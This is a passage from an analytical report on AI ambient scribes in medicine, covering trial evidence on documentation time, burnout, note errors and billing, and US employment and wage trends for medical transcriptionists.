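Suppose a patient says, "I quit the water pill, I was up four times a night," and the note reads "Stopped diuretic because of nocturia." The note is correct, though it shares no words with what the patient said. If it read "Started" instead of "Stopped", it would get the same score in a word-by-word comparison, but a doctor reading it would believe the opposite of what happened.

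A note should contain what the next reader needs, and everything in it should be true. O*NET listed deciding what to include among transcriptionists' tasks, but the doctor had already made most of those choices while dictating. With an ambient scribe, the language model makes them first. Reviewers may not agree on whether it chose well. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, outside reviewers who rated notes without knowing how the doctor had written them agreed poorly with one another.

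A language model can also hide errors from the speech recognition step before it. A model that writes fluent notes is likely to turn a garbled phrase such as "no facial Miami" into a sensible sentence that may be wrong.

### People behind the first products

Nuance, a speech software company that had owned a large transcription business, launched its ambient product, Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX), in 2020. At first, software drafted the note and Nuance's workers checked and finished it before the doctor saw it, which could take hours. This was close to back-end speech recognition, but with a conversation instead of dictation. DAX Copilot, which sends the draft straight to the doctor, came out in autumn 2023. Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* reports that Microsoft, which by then owned Nuance, described the product's first year in October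 2024. Augmedix, whose remote scribes were still writing the notes in 2020, added a software-only product at around the same time as DAX Copilot.

Early studies therefore need careful reading. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, discusses a Stanford study of DAX Copilot together with a University of Michigan Health-West study of the earlier DAX. If people were still finishing the notes in the Michigan study, its results reflect their work as well as the software's.

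### Two randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use DAX Copilot, to use its rival Nabla, or to write notes as usual. The two-month trial began in November 2024 and covered 14 specialties.

Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with DAX Copilot reduced it by 1.7% (95% confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase), so the trial found no clear effect for that product. The two intervals overlap considerably, so the trial is weak evidence that Nabla is the better product.

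UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind those percentages. Doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, without any new software, so only about 23 seconds of the saving can be attributed to Nabla. A study with no control group would have overstated the effect by nearly 80%.

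Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX Copilot in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it saved them about 78 seconds per note in those visits.

The Wisconsin trial was smaller, with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants using a product called Abridge. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, but in random order. Three groups started at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The university hospital and a federal grant paid for the trial, not the software company.

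Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribes cut documentation time by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the reduction was 0.34 hours and still significant. The reduction in work outside working hours was less robust. After they removed the top 3% of observations, it was 0.19 hours, and the confidence interval reached zero.

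The Wisconsin participants used the software for a median of 71% of notes, far more than the UCLA doctors did. They had to be willing to use it and see at least 20 patients a week, and 79% of them were women. Their frequent use and the high share of women probably raised the average saving, because the larger study described next found bigger savings among frequent users and among women.

### Sixteen minutes in a clinic day

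The largest study, published in April 2026, was not randomised. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. It compared the change in these 1,809 clinicians' hours with the change among colleagues without the tool over the same period.

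Access to an AI scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients, a reduction of about 10%. Total time in the EHR fell by 13.4 minutes, so some of the saved time apparently went to other work in the EHR. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

The same result looks less impressive in the unadjusted figures. The adopters' documentation time fell by under seven minutes, from 2.68 to 2.57 hours, while the non-adopters' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours. About half the measured benefit is therefore an increase that the adopters avoided, which assumes that their time would otherwise have risen too. The two groups had mostly moved in parallel before the scribes arrived, which supports that assumption, but clinicians at four of the five systems had chosen whether to adopt.

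Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes and surgeons only 7. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes, compared with 9.8 for the rest. Heavy use is partly a result of the savings, because clinicians whose drafts need little correction have the most reason to keep using the scribe. A hospital that pushed its light users to use it more would therefore not necessarily triple their savings.

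| Study | Clinicians | Use of the scribe | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial, Nabla | 238 across all three groups | 29.5% of visits | about 23 seconds a note |
| UCLA trial, DAX Copilot | same trial | 33.5% of visits | no significant change |
| Wisconsin trial, Abridge | 66 | median 71% of notes | 20–22 minutes a day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, several products | 8,581, of whom 1,809 had access | about a third of adopters used it in at least half of visits | 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours |

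Karandeep Singh, who heads health AI at the University of California, San Diego, puts the time saved in the two randomised trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day (OncoDaily, *Karandeep Singh*).

Simulations found much larger reductions in documentation time. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation when writing the note themselves and 11.2% when using an AI scribe, a relative reduction of 69.1%. Clinicians in a simulation use the scribe in every case assigned to it, whereas doctors in the UCLA trial did not use it in two out of three visits.

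Most of these studies rely on EHR time logs, which can miss work or count idle minutes. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), five observers instead timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, in line with the log-based results. Consultation length and total time per patient did not change significantly.

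Results from the second half of 2026 are similar. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which median documentation time fell modestly and notes got longer. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours charting fell by up to 16.6%, which is the best figure, not the average.

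The software may do more to get notes finished sooner than to reduce doctors' workload. In the 14 emergency departments, doctors completed their notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6 hours earlier for those they sent home. A family doctor or ward team can then use the note sooner, even if writing it took almost as long.

Human scribes appear to save doctors more time than AI scribes do. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two academic emergency departments in which human scribes reduced doctors' documentation time by 36%. The comparison is rough, because emergency departments differ from clinics and a human scribe normally stays for the whole shift.

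### Less burnout than the minutes explain

Doctors' reported well-being improved more than such small time savings would suggest. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group with both products, even though DAX Copilot saved no measurable time. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

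Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings "are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Burnout may also fall because doctors no longer have to type and listen at the same time. In Singapore, the clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6% without it. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin participants interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the software went away.

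Another explanation is that the doctors knew they had the tool, and many had wanted it, so they may well have rated their work more favorably for a while. The Wisconsin researchers found no sign that the benefit changed during the trial, which counts somewhat against this. The weakest evidence comes from before-and-after surveys such as *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no control group and found that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

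*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies of ambient scribes and treats the two randomised trials as the best evidence. It rates the certainty of the time savings as low. Its pooled estimates for burnout are also consistent with no improvement at another hospital.

### What the notes get wrong

A language model can leave something out, invent something, or get a fact wrong. Some of these factual errors hardly ever occurred with dictation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automatic checkers, gives examples of notes that report a symptom the patient denied, change dizziness to nausea, or attribute an uncle's illness to the father. The doctors at UCLA said omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common clinically significant inaccuracies.

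Published error figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things.

| Source | What reviewers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cited in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* | Nearly 13,000 sentences from AI summaries | 1.47% invented content, 3.45% omissions |
| *One note in three* | 565 notes from three commercial scribes | 618 verified errors |
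| Lukac and colleagues | Doctors' own impressions, on a five-point scale | Significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 and 2.8) |
| Afshar and Baumann | 7,966 notes, scored by a language model | Accuracy 4.44, thoroughness 4.57, apparently out of 5 |

The 1.47% invention rate is per sentence of the note, so if errors fell at random, about one in four 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invented sentence. The 3.45% omission rate is presumably per sentence of the conversation, because a missing fact is not one of the note's sentences. Conversations have far more sentences than notes, so omissions probably outnumber inventions by much more than 3.45 to 1.47.

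The researchers counted 618 errors in 565 notes, a little over one per note, but these were not all separate mistakes. They had two notes per consultation from one of the products, so the same mistake could be counted twice. They also reviewed the candidate errors again under four different standards, and recounted without two kinds of error that a link to the patient's record would have prevented. Depending on choices like these, two honest audits of the same notes could reach quite different totals.

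None of these figures is comparable with the error rates for dictated notes.

### Twenty products and two recordings

An official audit in Canada gave the worst results. The province of Ontario drew up a list of approved AI scribes from which doctors could buy, and its procurement agency tested each bidder with the same two simulated visits. Medical evaluators then read the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined their comments on the 20 products that won approval:

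- Nine invented content. Some added referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and evaluators also found the statement "no masses found" in a note of a visit where the subject had not come up.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two visits, and six did so in both.

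These are counts of products, so they don't show how often a typical note contains a mistake. A product that made a mistake once in two notes counts the same as one that would make it in every note. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

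The agency approved the products anyway because accuracy counted for little in its scoring. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a company could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points it needed.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that the errors had come up during testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. The auditor's evidence indicated that Ontario had met neither condition. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to check the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended making this confirmation mandatory, and the government says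 it has already acted on some of the recommendations.

The audit also describes a privacy failure that recalls the subcontracting cases of 2003 to 2005. In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool, which a former employee of an Ontario hospital had used, recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had not supplied an outside security audit.

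### Whether doctors catch the errors

Defenders of generative AI scribes rely on the doctor's review to catch errors, but there is little evidence on how well that review works. A two-month UCLA trial with 238 doctors recorded one mild adverse event, but a trial that short and small would probably miss rare serious harm. The doctors also reported occasional inaccuracies, but they could report only the errors they noticed.

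In the dictated notes that Zhou's team studied, which give the clearest measurement of how well review works, the doctor's review only halved the share with a significant error. Review probably works less well for ambient notes. A doctor who dictated a report had chosen its contents, so she might notice a gap on rereading. With an ambient draft, she has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing, perhaps at the end of a day with 20 patients. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* adds that people tend to trust a machine's draft and are probably less likely to spot a missing fact than a wrong one. To check thoroughly for omissions, the doctor would have to go back over the visit, which would use up much of the time the software saved.

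Software checkers share the weakness, as the title *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* indicates. The study reproduces instructions that tell the checking model to take each item in the note that differs from the transcript and judge whether it would mislead a clinician. A checker that starts from the note can find an invented drug, but nothing directs it to look for a symptom that the note omits. Because a language model gave both scores in Wisconsin, the high thoroughness score deserves less weight than the accuracy score.

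### Use and price in late 2026

UCLA Health says the technology is already deployed in thousands of American healthcare facilities, but a facility counts whether two of its doctors use the software or all of them do. Health systems' own figures are more informative. Across the five systems in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, 21% of clinicians had access by August 2025. The share was 7% at Mass General Brigham in Boston and 45% across the other four combined.

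Only 32% of the clinicians with access used the scribe in half or more of their visits, or 43% excluding the 452 whose use the vendors could not report. Use was higher at Wisconsin's health system, which by early 2026 had given the software to 556 clinicians, with a target of 800. They used it for 64.2% of eligible notes.

Patients have not been much of an obstacle. In the Wisconsin trial 22 patients refused, or 0.08%. At UCLA fewer than 10% did.

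*Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) presents a free alternative to commercial products, which it says start at US$99. If that is a monthly price per clinician, as is usual, the cheapest product costs about $1,200 a year. A human scribe cost $47,000 to $50,000 a year by the estimate given earlier, and a full-time remote scribe in India cost about $28,000 a year at $14 an hour.

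At that price the software doesn't have to save much time. Saving 16 minutes in a full clinic day is worth about $35 at $2.16 a minute, the lower estimate for a senior doctor's time, so three such days would cover a $99 monthly fee. As with self-typing, though, the doctor's time and the hospital's budget are separate. The hospital pays the fee, and it gets no money back if the doctor uses the 16 minutes to answer patients' messages or go home.

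### The disputed $167

Extra billing is one way for the hospital to recover the cost. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that clinicians with an AI scribe each brought in $167 more a month in visit fees (95% confidence interval $87 to $248), at the rates paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. That would cover a $99 product across most of the range, but not one that costs several times as much. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, and they did not subtract the price of the software.

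The extra money could have come from more visits or from higher charges for the same visits. American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels according to its complexity, and the note has to justify the level. The researchers mention both possibilities but did not separate them. By their figures, the extra visits might be enough to explain the money. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, or about 2.1 a month, which works out to $79 for each extra visit. That is roughly what Medicare pays for a routine follow-up, so doctors need not have changed how they coded their visits.

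Other evidence points to changes in coding. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored 6,110 notes from 0 to 10 on how well the billed diagnoses matched the note. Notes written with the AI scribe averaged 6.87 and the others 5.94. Hospitals can fairly call this an improvement in accuracy. Doctors who type their own notes late in the day leave things out, and the hospital then loses payment for work the doctors did.

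An insurer could accept the same scores and still object, because they show that the bill agrees with the note, but not that the note gives a fair picture of the visit. An ambient scribe picks up every complaint the patient mentions in passing, and Wong's summary confirms that notes get longer. If the software turns a passing remark into a documented problem, the note can support a higher charge even though the doctor did nothing more for the patient. The trial near Denver raised the same question about human scribes. Settling it would require comparing the recordings with the bills, which the billing studies described here did not do.

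### Two hundred and fifteen fewer users of scribes

The best evidence on human scribes' jobs is one slide in Afshar and Baumann's presentation. As the University of Wisconsin's health system rolled out the AI scribe, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes (people who work remotely) fell from 250 to 35. Spending on virtual scribes fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,500 for each of the 215 clinicians who stopped using one. The health system used the savings to fund a $2 million budget cut.

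The slide gives the number of customers but not the number of scribes. If the $4.4 million is an annual figure and doctors paid $12 to $25 an hour, as they did in 2020, it would have paid for 176,000 to 367,000 hours of work, or 88 to 183 full-time jobs. The presentation does not include the scribes' locations. Many remote scribes for American doctors are in India, and their jobs would not appear in American employment figures.

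One health system is not enough to establish what happened nationally, and Wisconsin had particular reason to switch because it was running a trial and had a budget to cut. But the cost difference applies elsewhere too. Employers can also shrink this workforce without layoffs. Turnover is so high that a hospital that stops replacing its scribes has few left after a year, so layoff counts would miss most of the decline.

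Some work remains for human scribes. In Wisconsin, 35 clinicians kept theirs, and the trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up a human scribe. Some human scribes also run errands such as booking beds, while the AI products in these studies only draft the note. A hospital that values those errands has less to gain from switching than one that only wants the typing done.

The slide shows the health system's spending but not scribes' earnings. In principle, cheap software limits what a scribe company can charge, and therefore what it can pay scribes. But pay was already low, and a company that cuts it further may be unable to hire anyone.

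The effect on the remaining transcriptionists is probably smaller, because most outpatient doctors had stopped using them before AI scribes arrived. Before the Wisconsin trial, 55 of the 66 participants typed at least some of their notes, 39 used the front-end speech recognition product Fluency Direct, and 12 used scribes. Only three listed dictation as a separate method. In those clinics, the AI scribe replaced typing that doctors had done themselves.

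The remaining transcriptionists mostly handle reports that a doctor dictates alone, such as operative reports and discharge summaries. An ambient scribe has no conversation to record when a surgeon dictates after an operation. A language model could still clean up the dictation, which would threaten the editor's job more directly than anything tested in these trials.

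## What US employment and wage figures show

American employers had 99,160 medical transcriptionists on their payrolls in 2002 and 41,550 in May 2025, a fall of 58%. Their median hourly wage rose from $13.05 to $19.43 over the same period, but prices rose faster, so the wage bought about 17% less in 2025 than in 2002.

These figures come from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey in which BLS asks employers how many people work for them in each occupation and what they pay them. OEWS is the best long-term record of this occupation, but it has two serious faults. It seems to count many medical scribes as transcriptionists, which hides part of the decline, and its figure for any single year can be far off.

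### The series since 2000

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a page of estimates for each year, starting here with 2000, followed by *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and then pages titled *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and so on. The job counts for 2024 and 2025 come from two websites that copy the official files, *Medical Transcriptionists — Job Outlook* and Wagedex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary* (2026). Wagedex also gives the wages for 2016 and 2024 and the inflation-adjusted pay from 2015 on. For earlier years, the last column adjusts pay using the same consumer price index, which was 179.8 in May 2002, 218.2 in May 2010 and 321.5 in May 2025.

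| Year | Jobs | Median hourly wage | In May 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 97,330 | $12.15 | $22.80 |
| 2001 | 94,090 | $12.72 | $23.00 |
| 2002 | 99,160 | $13.05 | $23.30 |
| May 2003 | 97,810 | $13.26 | $23.20 |
| May 2004 | 92,740 | $13.64 | $23.20 |
| May 2005 | 90,380 | $13.98 | $23.10 |
| May 2007 | 86,990 | $15.02 | $23.20 |
| May 2008 | 86,200 | $15.41 | $22.90 |
| May 2010 | – | $15.82 | $23.30 |
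| May 2011 | 76,570 | $16.10 | $22.90 |
| May 2016 | – | $17.17 | $23.00 |
| May 2018 | 53,730 | $16.72 | $21.40 |
| May 2019 | 55,780 | $16.05 | $20.10 |
| May 2020 | 49,530 | $16.96 | $21.30 |
| May 2021 | 55,830 | $14.47 | $17.30 |
| May 2022 | 48,680 | $16.70 | $18.40 |
| May 2023 | 52,420 | $17.82 | $18.80 |
| May 2024 | 43,070 | $18.05 | $18.50 |
| May 2025 | 41,550 | $19.43 | $19.40 |

A dash marks a year with a wage figure but no job count on the same basis as the other years. Wider counts, which include the self-employed, are available for both of those years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 95,100 jobs in 2010, and *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists*, a copy of the Bureau's occupational handbook, lists 57,400 in 2016.

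### The fall beside the stages

US employment in medical transcription barely changed while the first wave of Indian transcription companies rose and failed. It began to fall after 2003 and fell most steeply in the 2010s.

| Period | Jobs lost | Average fall per year | What was spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2008 | 12,960 | 2.3% | Offshore typing, back-end speech recognition |
| 2008–2011 | 9,630 | 3.9% | Back-end speech recognition, first EHR subsidies |
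| 2011–2018 | 22,840 | 4.9% | EHRs, front-end speech recognition, scribes |
| 2018–2022 | 5,050 | 2.4% | The same, more slowly |
| 2022–2025 | 7,130 | 5.1% | Ambient AI scribes |

About 64% of the total fall in employment, 36,670 of 57,610 jobs, came between 2008 and 2020. The 2020 count was unusually low, so the share drops to 53% if the period ends in 2021.

Employment of medical transcriptionists fell by only 13% between 2002 and 2008, although by 2008 companies had been sending work abroad for more than a decade and many hospitals already used drafts produced by software. It fell more sharply when doctors began to write their own notes in the EHR.

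Growth in offshore typing could explain a good part of the early decline in US employment. The number of transcriptionists in India rose from close to 12,000 in 2004 to 20,000 in 2007. At between a third and three-quarters of American productivity, the 8,000 additional workers did the work of 2,700 to 6,000 Americans. US employment fell by 5,750 jobs between May 2004 and May 2007. This comparison is rough because the two Indian figures come from different sources, and it ignores any growth in dictation.

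The survey's estimates fluctuate too much for three years of data to show much about whether ambient AI scribes caused the fall since 2022, though the timing fits.

### How far to trust a single year

Between May 2020 and May 2021 the number of transcriptionists rose by 13% and their median wage fell by 15%. A year later both had roughly returned to their 2020 levels, and nothing that happened in American hospitals explains the swing.

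Part of the apparent rise in employment from 2020 to 2021 is sampling error. The 2020 estimate had a relative standard error of 4.8%, so the true number was probably between 45,000 and 54,000. For 2021 the range was about 52,000 to 60,000. Because the ranges overlap, employment may not have risen.

A few large employers can also move the figures. Management and technical consulting firms employed 310 transcriptionists in 2019, 1,750 in 2021, 360 in 2023 and 1,680 in 2025. The transcriptionists' average pay was $13.36 an hour in 2021 and $23.01 in 2023. These swings seem to come from one or two large companies moving in and out of the sample or the category, rather than from firms hiring and laying off transcriptionists.

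The survey also combines data from several years. For its *Northeast Ohio Occupational Wage Estimates*, the Ohio Department of Job and Family Services used half of the 2012 survey, all of 2013 and 2014, and half of 2015. If the national figures work the same way, employers' answers are on average about 15 months old, and each decline in the table happened about a year earlier than the date shown.

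Each estimate pools several survey rounds. The rounds that first entered the estimate in May 2021, when the count jumped by 6,300, left it in May 2024, when the count fell by 9,350. Part of the 2024 drop may therefore come from the unusual 2021 data leaving the estimate. The ten-year trend is solid, but one year's figure can't reliably date a turning point.

Changes in the definition of this occupation probably moved few jobs into or out of the category. Wagedex warns that occupational definitions changed in 2018 and 2021, but the wording for this occupation on the Bureau's pages is identical from 2011 to 2023. The older wording, still in use in 2008, specified "transcribing machines with headset and foot pedal", while the newer wording refers to "various electronic devices". People who typed from recordings fit both definitions.

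### Hospitals gave up the job first and most

Job losses were uneven across employers. The table tracks the three main groups. The business support services group includes transcription companies.

| Employer | 2002 | 2008 | 2011 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | 39,140 | 36,110 | 29,200 | 11,330 | 4,980 | 4,440 |
| Physicians' offices | 34,480 | 23,960 | 20,720 | 13,440 | 18,360 | 15,880 |
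| Business support services | 11,890 | 13,380 | 14,840 | 16,540 | 16,200 | 11,220 |
| All others | 13,650 | 12,750 | 11,810 | 12,420 | 12,880 | 10,010 |

Over the whole period, general hospitals cut 89% of their transcriptionist jobs. Those 34,700 jobs make up 60% of the national loss. Hospitals employed 39% of transcriptionists in 2002. By 2025, all hospitals employed 11% of about 42,000 transcriptionists, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

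Most of the early losses were in physicians' offices, which accounted for 10,520 of the 12,960 jobs lost between 2002 and 2008. Hospitals still had 39,650 transcriptionists in May 2005, slightly more than in 2002. A small practice could send its dictation to an outside company, whereas a hospital would have had to close a whole department. Many hospitals in that period were also using software drafts to cut overtime and contractors before they cut staff.

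Hospitals lost 17,870 transcriptionist jobs between 2011 and 2018, 78% of the national decline in those years. During the same period, they adopted EHRs and outsourced or closed their transcription departments. American contractors added only 1,700 jobs, so most of the lost hospital jobs did not reappear at another American employer in this occupation. The rest of the work went to doctors, software, or typists abroad, or disappeared because hospitals dictated less.

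The most surprising figures are for physicians' offices, where the number of workers counted as medical transcriptionists fell until 2018 and then grew by 37% in five years, while doctors were typing and dictating their own notes. Demand for transcription doesn't explain that growth, but the spread of scribes could.

### Pay held up until about 2016

Median pay for transcriptionists, adjusted for inflation, was about $23 an hour in every year with data from 2001 to 2011. It was still about $23 in 2016, although the occupation had lost more than a third of its jobs since 2001. The median then fell to a low of $17.30 in 2021 before recovering part of the loss.

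Transcriptionists' pay also fell relative to that of other workers. Their median annual wage was $32,900 in May 2010, or 97% of the median for all occupations, and $40,410 in May 2025, or 79%. The gap widened mainly because transcriptionists' median wage fell 17% after inflation over those 15 years, while the all-occupation median rose only about 2%.

Median pay was flat until 2016, although many editors reported that their line rates had halved. Differences between employers explain this. Average pay in hospitals kept pace with prices for two decades, while average pay at transcription companies started at about the same level and ended a third lower.

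| Year | General hospitals, mean hourly wage in May 2025 dollars | Business support services, same measure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $24.10 | $23.10 | 4% |
| 2008 | $24.20 | $22.20 | 8% |
| 2011 | $24.50 | $20.60 | 16% |
| 2018 | $25.10 | $19.30 | 23% |
| 2023 | $24.10 | $15.90 | 34% |

Median wages show much the same pattern over a shorter period. In 2010 the median transcriptionist at a business support firm earned $27,910, 19% less than the $34,370 earned at a hospital. In 2025 the medians were $33,280 and $46,750, a difference of 29%, but the lower figure covers all administrative and support services, a broader category. Wagedex's 2025 median for business support services alone is $32,220, 31% below the hospital median.

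The contractors' wages fell from $14.99 an hour in 2008 to $14.46 in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. Software drafts were taking over at the big transcription companies during those years, and there were still too few scribes to pull the average down. The drop is the best official evidence that cuts in line rates lowered hourly earnings. Those cuts did not apply at hospitals that paid by the hour.

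As hospitals closed their departments, the remaining jobs shifted towards the employers that paid least. If each type of employer had kept its 2002 share of jobs, average pay in 2023 would have been about $20.50 an hour instead of $18.79. The shift accounts for a little under half of the fall in real average pay since 2002. The rest came from lower real pay within each type of employer, mainly the contractors.

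### Scribes in the count

BLS has no separate code for medical scribes, and O*NET OnLine lists their job title under medical transcriptionists. The official definition of that occupation covers only transcribing reports that doctors have recorded, not taking notes in the room. But a scribe company that fills in the survey still has to choose a code for its staff, and this is one of the nearest.

The workers' ages are the strongest evidence that many medical scribes are counted as transcriptionists. Data USA's *Medical transcriptionists*, a profile based on Census Bureau household data, counts 44,322 people in the occupation in 2024, 41% of them aged 20 to 24. That age group makes up 9% of all American workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. About 43% of the transcriptionists had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification,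 and the most common degree subject was biology.

Gary David's respondents in 2007 were older than the general population, and medical transcription has never required a degree. Scribe companies recruit biology graduates in their early twenties in the year before medical school. The places with the most "transcriptionists" are also consistent with scribe recruitment, since they are the parts of Los Angeles, Austin and Santa Barbara County that contain large university campuses.

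Other figures are consistent with this. Workers in the Census data earned an average of $25,931 in 2024, far below the OEWS median of $37,550, as one would expect if many worked part-time. In the Census data, 29% of workers reported working in hospitals, compared with about a tenth in the OEWS, which surveys employers. Scribes who work in an emergency department but are employed by a scribe company may well tell the Census that they work for the hospital.

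Two household series also differ. Data USA's count fell only 7% between 2014 and 2024, from 47,894 to 44,322, though the site mislabels this decade-long change as an annual rate. *Employed full time* (2026), a table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, counts only women working full-time as employees and shows a fall from 31,000 to 15,000 over the same period. The yearly figures fluctuate because the sample is small, but three-year averages also fell, from 35,000 in 2011–2013 to 16,000 in 2023–2025. If young part-timers, more of them men, were replacing older full-time women, the total would change little while the full-time count halved.

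About 14,700 of the 44,322 people in the Census count were outside the 20–34 age group. If the actual typists and editors had the same age mix as all American workers, 66% of whom are 35 or older, there were about 22,000 of them in 2024. There were fewer if they were older than average, as David's survey suggests. Their number would then have fallen by at least 77% since 2002, not 58%.

An estimate based on Minnesota and Wisconsin, where transcription was most concentrated, is even lower. Together they had 7,230 transcriptionists in 2008 and 860 in 2025, a fall of 88%. At that rate of loss, only about 10,000 jobs would remain nationwide. That is probably too low, because some hospitals in the two states must have sent their work to contractors elsewhere. A range of 10,000 to 22,000 is reasonable, though it rests on untested assumptions.

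Texas doesn't neatly fit the national pattern, as its number of transcriptionists rose from 4,450 in 2011 to 7,520 in 2025. Their median wage of $42,900 is above the national median and high for a scribe, which makes the obvious explanation, that the increase came from scribes, less likely.

The survey's count of 49,530 could not have included even half of the 100,000 scribes that the industry estimated were working in 2020. Either many scribes were counted under other codes, perhaps as medical assistants, or the industry's estimate was too high.

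Counting scribes makes the loss of transcription jobs look smaller than it was. It probably also makes the fall in pay look larger, because low-paid newcomers pull down the median even if nobody who stayed took a cut. Real median pay began to slip after 2016, when the number of scribes was growing quickly, and physicians' offices and scribe companies could both have contributed. The 17% fall in real pay is therefore not a reliable measure of the pay cut a typical transcriptionist took. Hospital transcriptionists may have taken almost no cut, while those at the large contractors may have taken a much bigger one.

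### Typists the survey never counted

The wider count gives some idea of how many self-employed transcriptionists OEWS leaves out. In 2010 it was 95,100, and judging by the figures for 2008 and 2011, probably about 80,000 of those were employees. The other 15,000 or so were self-employed. In 2025 the wider count was 42,000 and the count of employees was 41,550, so hardly any self-employed transcriptionists were left.

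US medical transcription employment fell 56% from 2010 to 2025 when contractors are included, and about 48% among employees alone. Contract work disappeared first and almost completely, as one would expect if hospitals were using software drafts instead of outside help.

The figures also leave out typists abroad and Americans who typed medical reports under other job titles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in an older edition of its handbook that medical secretaries "also may transcribe as part of their jobs". When a doctor took over typing letters from a clinic's secretary, the statistics did not record the loss of a transcription job.

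### Where the typists went

No study seems to have followed transcriptionists after they lost their jobs, so what became of them is mostly guesswork. The surveys count the people in an occupation at one moment and can't show whether someone who left in 2013 retired, retrained or kept looking for work.

Some managers moved staff to other tasks, according to accounts from the industry. Ordinary turnover could also have absorbed much of the decline. Even in the worst long stretch, from 2011 to 2018, the occupation shrank by 4.9% a year, and an employer can often manage that by not replacing people who leave. But that rate is an average, and hospitals that closed a whole department cut all of its jobs. The crowds of applicants Kivi described in 2018 also suggest that many transcriptionists were still competing for the remaining work.

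The handbook's list of similar occupations at least shows what the nearest alternatives paid.

| Occupation | Median pay, 2010 | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionists | $32,900 | $40,410 |
| Medical assistants | $28,860 | $45,690 |
| Medical records staff | $32,350 | $51,140 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | $34,660 | $48,310 |
| Receptionists | $25,240 | $38,010 |

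In 2010, a transcriptionist would have taken a pay cut of about 12% at the median to become a medical assistant, or 23% to become a receptionist. Related jobs usually paid less, which helps explain why so many transcriptionists stayed and accepted lower line rates. By 2025, moving to a medical assistant job meant a 13% raise, and moving to medical records meant a 27% raise.

Those medians describe people already established in the jobs, not a newcomer of 55. Most of the alternatives also require going to a clinic or an office, while most of David's respondents worked from home. Someone who had chosen transcription because she had children or a sick relative to look after may not have been able to take a better-paid job at a front desk.

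## Task-based models tested on the case

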